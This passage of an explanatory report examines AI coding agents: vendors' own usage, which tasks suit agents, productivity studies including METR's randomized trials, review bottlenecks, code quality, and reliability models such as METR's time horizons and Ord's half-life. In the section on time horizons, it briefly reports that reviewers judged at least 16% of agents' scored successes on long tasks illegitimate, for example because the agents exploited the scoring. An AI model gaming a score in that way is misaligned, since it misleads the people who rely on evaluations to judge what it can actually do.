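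### The vendors' own code

Cursor and Cognition rely heavily on their own agents. Ma reports in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that cloud agents produce more than 40% of the PRs Cursor merges into its main codebase. At Cognition, as of May 2026, Devin committed 89% of the engineers' code, and local agents committed the rest. In the 2025 review, Devin made about a third of the commits to Cognition's web app. The two figures measure different things, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

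These figures show that a software company can work this way, but other companies probably won't match them soon. The vendors' engineers know their agents' abilities well and can change the product when an agent fails. Their codebases are only a few years old. The vendors also have a commercial reason to use the agents as much as possible. And a commit by Devin may contain code that an engineer specified in detail and sent back several times.

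According to Ma, the quality of a cloud agent's work depends most on whether its machine has everything a developer's computer would have, such as the right software and access to the services the code needs. If something is missing, the agent often keeps running but does slightly worse work. Cursor's engineers learned to trace such problems back to the machine. A bank with 30-year-old systems may find it much harder to give an agent a working copy of them, and may wrongly blame the model when the results are poor.

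### What suitable tasks have in common

The successful projects mostly meet four conditions: the specification is clear, the result is easy to check, the task is repetitive, and a mistake does limited harm. Few tasks meet all four perfectly. For example, Itaú's treasury team needed a screen for an internal pricing calculator and had no one available to build it. Devin successfully built it from a written specification within a day, although the task came up only once.

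Review time often determines whether handing over a task saves any time. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours by hand, and writing instructions for the agent takes 20 minutes. The agent succeeds two times out of three, and the engineer does the task by hand when it fails. If review takes 40 minutes, the average is about 2 hours 20 minutes per task. If review takes three hours, the average rises to 4 hours 40 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. Repetitive tasks are better suited to handing over because people can write one playbook and use it hundreds of times.

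The carmaker's customs workflow fits these conditions well. It was a batch job, which processes a set of data without anyone waiting and produces a predictable output. Devin couldn't run the original COBOL, because that needs a mainframe. But the company had records of the old program's inputs and of its outputs, which served as both the specification and the check. Devin wrote a new version in Python, ran it on the same inputs and corrected it until the outputs matched. After each session, Devin helped improve the playbook, which made the next session easier.

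Even this check covered only cases in the records. If the old program had a special rule for a type of shipment that hadn't come up recently, the new version could omit that rule and still match every recorded output. A careful company would keep the old program available for a while and compare the two on new shipments.

Cognition thinks agents cannot migrate live COBOL systems, which serve users in real time, on their own. These systems' behavior depends on decades of accumulated data, so there is no safe copy to experiment on and no clean set of inputs and outputs to compare. A mistake could also reach customers immediately. Cognition estimates that batch jobs, which do have inputs and outputs that are easy to compare, make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations, so at least half of the work lacks this check.

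Agents do even worse with ambiguous feature requests. Suppose the company with the invoice software asks an agent to "make overdue invoices less of a hassle for customers". The agent might add reminder emails, payment in installments or a longer grace period. It can write tests for any of these and pass them all, and the reviewer may not find out until the PR is finished that the company wanted something else. If the agent chose emails and someone merged the change too quickly, thousands of customers might get a reminder that the company can't take back.

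A person can make the same request much more suitable for an agent by deciding what it means, though that is the part of the work the agent was likely to get wrong. The instruction might then ask for a button on each overdue invoice that gives the customer 14 more days, once per invoice, with no late fee during that time and no emails. An agent can test each of those rules, and a reviewer can try the button in a few minutes. The company can also offer it to a few customers first.

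## Do teams deliver more, and does the code stay maintainable?

Developers who use coding agents merge more PRs, and at one closely studied company the number per developer doubled in about a year. But the number of finished releases increases much less than the amount of code, and people review a smaller share of the changes. Studies disagree about whether the code becomes harder to maintain.

### Why more code need not mean more software

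Suppose a new feature at the company with the invoice software takes ten working days to reach customers. Writing the code takes three days, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing take the other seven. An agent that halves the writing time saves a day and a half, or 15%. Even an agent that writes the code instantly saves only 30%. If the agent writes twice as much code as the feature needs, review takes longer and the saving shrinks.

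Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this loss in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. After adopting agents that they watch, developers produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more PRs, but only 20% more releases, which are published versions of the software. With completion tools, the increases were 228% for lines, 36% for commits and 10% for releases. For developers who used completion, watched agents and cloud agents together, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. MIT Sloan explains that the 30% doesn't include any effect of cloud agents, because these agents can't release software themselves.

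Economists call this a weak-link problem, since the slowest step limits the whole chain. Demirer and colleagues express it as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. In their type of model, if code and human work have equal weight at a given stage, doubling the code raises that stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.)

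Releases are an imperfect measure of delivery, though. A team that releases every two weeks may put twice as many features into each version without releasing more often. The figure also covers only developers who had made releases before adopting the tool, and it misses companies' internal software. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

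Large counts of agents' output are easy to find. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 PRs a week that contain no human-written code. Measuring Stripe's gain would require knowing what its engineers would have delivered without the agents. Comparing output before and after adoption doesn't show this, because developers often try a new tool when they are starting a busy project, and their output would have risen anyway. A controlled comparison measures output over the same period with and without the tool, ideally with developers randomly assigned to use it or not.

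### METR's randomized trials

Early randomized trials tested completion tools and mostly found large gains. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with a completion tool finished 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do in mature open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*

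With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They had worked on these projects for years, which made their speed without AI hard to beat, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. The models are now far out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times remains relevant, because many companies still measure the benefits of AI by asking their engineers.

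In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 developers from its first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable estimates of the true effect, mainly because the developers who gain the most from AI had become unwilling to work without it.

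Some developers refused to join the trial because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer described leaving out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

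A trial can understate the time an agent saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long by hand, and an agent halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. The agent would save 17% of the developer's total time, but a trial that left out that third would measure no saving.

METR found other problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. Developers who switched to another task while the agent worked had trouble saying how long the first one had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work, such as the amount of testing or documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, so the finished work wasn't always comparable. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding developers up by early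 2026, but says its data are only weak evidence of how much.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing developers and tasks, which raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. The author chose assumptions that favor a high figure to see how much selection could matter, so the 20% isn't a best guess.

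The first trial had some of the same bias. One participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). The slowdown may therefore have been smaller across all the developers' work than on the tasks METR timed.

METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning developers rather than individual tasks to work with or without AI. The last option stops developers from holding back tasks but makes it even harder to recruit them. In May 2026 METR also ran a survey with separate questions about speed and the value of the work. The two can differ because developers take on different tasks when they have agents. Someone may finish ten small improvements that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, which is a large gain in speed but perhaps a small one in value.

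### Projects that adopted Cursor

Without random assignment, researchers can compare how adopters and similar non-adopters change over time. If output grows by 40% in projects that adopt an agent and by 10% in similar projects that don't, researchers attribute the 30-percentage-point difference to the agent. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the agent, which researchers check by comparing their growth before adoption.

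*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise and made 55% more commits, but the gain was gone after two months.

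The effects on code quality lasted. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30.3% on average. Code complexity rose by 41.6% according to the paper's results, although its discussion section gives 25%. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow, so the invoice software would score worse with nested special cases for each month than with one rule for every month.

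Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. After the researchers controlled for the size and growth of each codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The 41.6% increase therefore mainly reflects the extra code to maintain, and the 9% is closer to measuring how much harder that code was to read.

The study also found that projects slow down as warnings and complexity build up. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the speed gain from Cursor, so this can't be the main reason the gain disappeared. More likely, many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Projects were still producing code faster in months when developers edited their Cursor configuration.

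These were mostly small projects, with a median of three contributors, and Cursor was a much weaker product at the time. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, a follow-up by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu from the same university, studied agents that open their own PRs. It found large early gains in speed only where the agent was the first AI tool the project had visibly used. A team that already uses Cursor should therefore expect less from adding a cloud agent than a team with no AI tools.

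### Companies

A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago is more favorable to Cursor. It found that companies merged 39% more PRs after Cursor made its agent the default, a result Cursor promoted on its website in November 2025. The figure comes from comparing 24 organizations that used Cursor with eight that didn't, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Developers did not undo merged changes significantly more often in the short run, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of the work.

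The comparison group has only eight organizations, so one unusual company could noticeably change the result. The study also measures merged PRs, which are several steps away from delivered software. Oskar Schulz, Cursor's president, acknowledged that no single measure captures the economic effect of these tools. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar also found that experienced developers were more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its work. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on developers' skills, which a company can't buy with the product.

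The most detailed evidence comes from a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged PRs within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave the developers Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on use.

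Average output rose from 21.2 PRs per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of this increase came when the target was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when that person started using AI and then kept growing with use. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, the study attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. However, its estimates of the average effect of adopting AI vary by method. The simplest model gives 42%, while two that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give 14% to 18%, and one of those two results could be due to chance. These stricter methods probably understate a gain that grows over time.

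The announced target doesn't seem to have led people to split single changes into several PRs, since the median PR grew from 35 lines to 61 and the share of very small PRs fell. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the additional features were worth to customers.

The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. This helps explain why METR's first trial, set in mature projects, found a slowdown while other studies found gains. It also suggests that companies whose main product is a 15-year-old codebase may benefit less. The researchers regard the company they studied as close to a best case, given its enthusiasm for AI and unlimited budget.

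Industry surveys cover far more companies in less depth. Google's DORA program, which studies software delivery, reported in 2025 that 90% of respondents used AI. Most felt more productive, according to *Vibe Coding*. Dubach cites June 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more PRs and completed 21% more tasks, but their PR review time was 91% higher. Company-wide measures of delivery, such as how quickly changes reach users, stayed flat.

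By May 2026 Faros was tracking 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still gaining, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per PR had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros benefits when managers worry about these problems, and its figures can't show that AI caused the bugs. But the figures are a reason not to treat more merged PRs as proof that a company is delivering more.

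### Cognition's estimate of hours saved

Cognition wanted a measure that customers could convert into money. Its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes an agent that reviews each finished Devin run and estimates how many hours an engineer would have needed for the same result. The number of lines changed is a poor substitute, since a two-line fix can take hours of investigation. In Cognition's data, it explained only 27% of the variation in engineers' time estimates.

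The system first discards runs that produced nothing useful. It keeps a run that opened PRs only if at least one was merged. If a run opened none, for example because the task was to find the cause of a bug, a model judges whether the run made progress. The model rejects 1% to 20% of these runs, depending on the customer.

The estimating agent then reads the user's messages, the code and the full record of the run. It tries to work out how a person would have done the work, ignoring detours that only the agent took. It credits Devin only with what the user hadn't already worked out. If the developer in the invoice example had named the faulty file and described the fix, Devin would get credit for making the change but not for the diagnosis. The estimate always assumes an engineer with the right expertise, so it isn't inflated when the user is a designer who couldn't have written the code.

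To test the system, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their runs would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of the runs to develop the system's instructions and the other 233 to evaluate its estimates. The correlation between the system's estimates and the users' was 0.74 on a logarithmic scale. About half of the system's estimates were between half and double the user's answer.

The first version's estimates were far too low, so Cognition corrected them with the formula *h* = 2.28 × *m*^0.923, where *m* is the model's estimate and *h* is the corrected one. An initial estimate of three hours becomes about 6.3 hours. The correction makes the estimates agree with what users reported, so they are only as accurate as those reports.

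Cognition lists this as a weakness. The hours are self-reported, and the users Cognition interviewed on video knew they were talking to the company. They were volunteers, probably more engaged than most users, and may have chosen few failed runs. The hours also don't measure value, because an hour on a project the company later cancels counts as much as an hour on a critical bug. If a merged change contains a subtle bug that takes two days to find, the system still counts the change as time saved.

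Cognition replies that individual errors cancel out over many runs, which is true of random errors. But about half of the remaining disagreement came from some users consistently giving higher figures than others, and many runs by only a few users won't average that out. An error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction won't cancel however many runs or users are included.

The system may still overstate the true hours, even though its total was lower than the users'. The users' total was 1.4 times the system's, so the system's would be too high only if users overestimated by more than 40%. METR's first trial suggests they could. Developers in that trial thought AI had saved 20% of their time when tasks had really taken 19% longer, which means they overestimated the time needed without AI by almost 50%. However, they were using a different product, and estimating a whole run may be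 easier than estimating a small saving.

The company also saved less time than the estimate, which counts the work Devin replaced without subtracting the hours people spent writing instructions and reviewing the result.

### Review as the limiting step

At the company with the doubling target, PRs grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many PRs per reviewer. A paper by He, Agarwal and colleagues shows that the company coped by having people review a smaller share of PRs (68%, down from 89%) and an AI tool review a larger share (84%, up from about 19%).

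The share of PRs on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, so almost all the additional reviews were approvals without comments.

PRs labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also got about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed longer to understand and discuss the code. The extra effort per PR is modest, and most of the reviewers' extra work comes from the much larger number of PRs.

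In public projects, it is less clear that reviewers do more work on agents' PRs than on human ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* examined 92,042 comments on agents' PRs and found that 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The rate for PRs by people in the same repositories was not clearly different. The paper also cites a study in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' PRs than of human ones. That could mean that the agents' code needed less correction, or that nobody looked closely.

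Many agent-written PRs are merged without a recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* sampled 230 merged agent PRs from May and June 2026, in public repositories that belong to an organization or have at least 10 stars. GitHub recorded a human reviewer for 55.7% of them. The share was 87.5% for Cursor and 41.7% for Devin, whose PRs typically merged within 17 minutes. In a later sample of 268 PRs across all agents, Amplifying found a human reviewer for 45.5%, but the samples are too small to show a trend.

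### Defects, rework and security after merging

Code quality evidently didn't collapse at the company He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, although weaker review should let more faults through. The share of PRs that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written PR, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature there.

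But both measures miss a lot. The study had no data on production incidents, and many faults take longer than two weeks to appear. A colleague, not the author, may fix the bug, or a team may patch a bad change rather than undo it. The company also decided which PRs to label as AI-written and may have used AI for safer changes. So the rise in incidents per PR that Faros reported and this company's stable record could both be accurate.

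Researchers at TU Delft and UC Davis followed 110,000 pull requests and found that projects rewrote agents' code more than human code after merging it, according to Tandemly's *When agents commit to open source*. The agents' code may have been poor, but agents may also be more popular in young, fast-moving projects, where rewriting is common.

He, Agarwal and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended software that others had written with or without AI. The AI-assisted code was no harder to work with. This is better evidence about maintainability than a complexity score, which was designed for human-written code and measures difficulty only indirectly. But a person had worked on that code with the AI. The result may not hold for a cloud agent's PR that a reviewer approved without comment, because perhaps nobody understands that code.

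How people use AI seems to affect how well they understand the code it writes. In an Anthropic experiment that ITPro describes, participants who asked the AI to explain the code, or studied it themselves after the AI had written it, took longer but understood it better. A company that measures its engineers by merged PRs discourages them from taking that extra time.

There is even less evidence on security flaws after merging. Tests of older models found many vulnerabilities in the code they wrote, but experiments with developers gave mixed results on whether AI help makes software less secure. The static-analysis warnings in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* include possible security flaws, but the study doesn't count these separately from other problems, and some are false alarms, so it can't show how many exploitable flaws reached the finished software.

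### Can better models and automatic review reduce the burden?

Much of the bad news comes from studies of older products. Developers in METR's first trial were 19% slower with AI tools, while those who also took part in the second were about 18% faster in that trial, though the second figure is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release and found that their gains grew during 2025, as Anthropic released stronger models. Stronger models should also write better code, which would need less correction.

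He, Agarwal and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of developers' practice with AI. Their method showed as large a jump for an invented model release in August 2025 as for the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, and that alone could explain the rise. The gain is real either way, but a company that expects to get it just by adopting the next model may be disappointed.

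The company with the doubling target moved much of its reviewing to AI, and its simple measures of quality held steady. That is a strong point in favor of automatic review, which Cursor and Cognition both sell. Unlike a tired engineer, an AI reviewer reads every line of the four-hundredth PR as carefully as the first, and it can catch routine faults before a person spends time on them.

But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research showing that developers act on comments from AI reviewers less often than on comments from human reviewers. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. If an agent gets a billing rule wrong and writes tests to match, a second model that sees only the change and its description is unlikely to catch the error, while someone who knows how the company bills its customers might catch it immediately.

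He, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which PRs can merge without human review. The invoice company might let an AI reviewer approve corrections to its help pages but require an engineer to read every change to the code that calculates what customers owe.

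## Why do small error rates matter so much in long runs?

An agent can get 99% of its steps right and still fail most of its long runs. Suppose a run has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, the run succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. A run of 100 steps then succeeds about 37% of the time if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 90% of the time if that rate rises to 99.9%.

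| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Run length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the success rate for the whole run falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. In this model, each extra nine of reliability per step (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) allows a run about ten times as long. That improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem slower than it is.

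### Repairing errors

Most wrong steps in coding don't ruin the run, because the agent can find and fix them. In the invoice example, the agent's first edit was wrong for December, a test failed, and the agent corrected the code on the next turn. Suppose the agent errs with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors. The probability of an unrepaired error at each step is *e*(1 − *r*), so a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*. If the agent errs at 1% of steps, repairing 90% of those errors leaves unrepaired errors at 0.1% of steps and raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

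Catching and fixing 90% of an agent's errors has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many. Tests and error messages therefore matter as much as a better model, and customers have more control over them. A team can't retrain Claude, but it can write tests for untested code or make an error message name the file and value at fault. The last few percentage points matter most. Raising *r*, the share of errors caught and fixed, from 90% to 95% halves the remaining errors and doubles the length of run the agent can manage, while raising it from 0 to 5% lengthens the run by only about 5%.

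Some errors are harder to catch than others, but the formula treats them all the same. If one error in ten is a misunderstanding of the request, and the agent builds the same misunderstanding into its tests, *r* can't rise above 90% no matter how many tests it runs.

Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information.

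### METR's time horizons

Steps in real projects differ too much for anyone to measure a single *p*, so METR measures success against the length of the task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then starts six independent runs of the agent on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

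A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the code, as a new hire would be, so someone who knew the project might need much less than two hours.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. METR then corrected a mistake in its method and lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

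Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and it is this wide because the agent already solved most of the tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version METR (2026) released in January take a person eight hours or more. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

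METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The work-week figure presumably refers to METR's usual 50% success rate.

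The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, for example because the agent had exploited the scoring.

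### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, starts from the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task for an agent that hasn't failed yet. (The minutes are human working time.) If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

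S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T50),

where T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the *p*^*n* model with minutes in place of steps. T50 then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, and doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

Setting S(*t*) to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives *t* = T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the length by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

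METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon that could confirm Ord's ratios. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the ratios hold, then at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length almost two years after they reached 50%.

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's data for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The first is about a quarter of the second, whereas an exponential curve predicts about a third, but the difference is within the margin of error.

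### Evidence against a constant hazard

Ord's formula assumes a constant hazard, which makes the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter across the models METR tested. In METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, it was almost 14 times shorter.

The people METR timed fit a constant hazard even less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when he should square it.) Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes.

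Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a declining one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a blogger, Hamilton, who found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard declines as a task goes on.

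If that is right, an agent that has survived the early part of a long run is more likely to finish than the half-life model implies. But the same curve can appear even if every task has a constant hazard. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half, which are harder, have a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched this rate would predict that it completes 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 29%. Almost all of those successes are on the easier kind of task, which is the only reason the hazard seems to fall with length.

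Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that it applies to the kinds of curve that METR and Hamilton fitted. Even an accurate curve of this kind can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Zhao therefore used METR's repeated runs of the same task, which help separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. No model's results clearly showed a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the hazard seemed to rise.

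That finding depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones. It also disappears in METR's newer dataset if the analysis uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. The hazard may also seem to rise because long tasks are harder for agents than one would expect from how long they take people. To settle the question, researchers would need to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

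The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of human time, AI would be much more likely to fail the longer tasks.

This matters most to customers who need high reliability. By Ord's ratio, an agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time. By the ratio from the first Opus 4.6 estimates, it would reach 80% only on tasks of less than three hours.

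Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the gap can be wide in real work too. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If a typical task in that group takes three hours, the half-life formula gives an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Ratios in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the agents' 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes.

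Differences between types of task probably explain much of this. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Naam also discusses the objection that some in-house tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of an agent's tasks are impossible, it can't reach an 80% success rate at any task length, however few mistakes it makes on the rest.

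### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate of 50% can mean that an agent completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never the others. METR found that on tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Two measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. The table compares an agent that completes every task half the time with one like GPT-5, assuming that the second agent also succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results are mixed.

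| | Every task succeeds half the time | A third always, a third never, a third half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of four runs (pass@4) | 94% | 65% |
| All four runs (pass^4) | 6% | 35% |

The second agent is more predictable but gains less from retries. In METR's data, runs of the same task agree more often than they would by chance. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

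Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard were constant, four runs would carry the same risk as one run four times as long, so the four-run length would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If each task either always succeeded or always failed, the two lengths would be the same.

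The right measure depends on how a team uses the agent. For a developer who starts four cloud agents on a bug and keeps the best fix, pass@4 is the relevant measure, provided that tests or a quick look can identify a good fix. If each result takes an hour to review, the three extra attempts may take more time than they save. If the agent always fails a task, more attempts won't help, and the developer has to change something else, such as the instruction, the tools or the model.

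Pass^k matters more for work that an agent repeats unattended, like kickflow's daily search for performance improvements. If such a job succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 working days without a failure.

Consistency is one dimension of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which borrows from fields such as nuclear safety. Two others are robustness, which is how well an agent copes when conditions change, and predictability, which is whether it can recognize that it is likely to fail. The paper argues that more capable models don't automatically become more reliable, so developers should test reliability separately. Predictability helps even if the agent makes just as many errors, because an agent that stops to ask when unsure gives a person the chance to make the repair, which raises *r*.

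### Do errors make more errors likely?

Sinha and colleagues tested models on long runs of a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

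The models also became less accurate as the runs continued, so *p* wasn't constant. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns before asking for the next answer. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which shows that the length of the text caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell.

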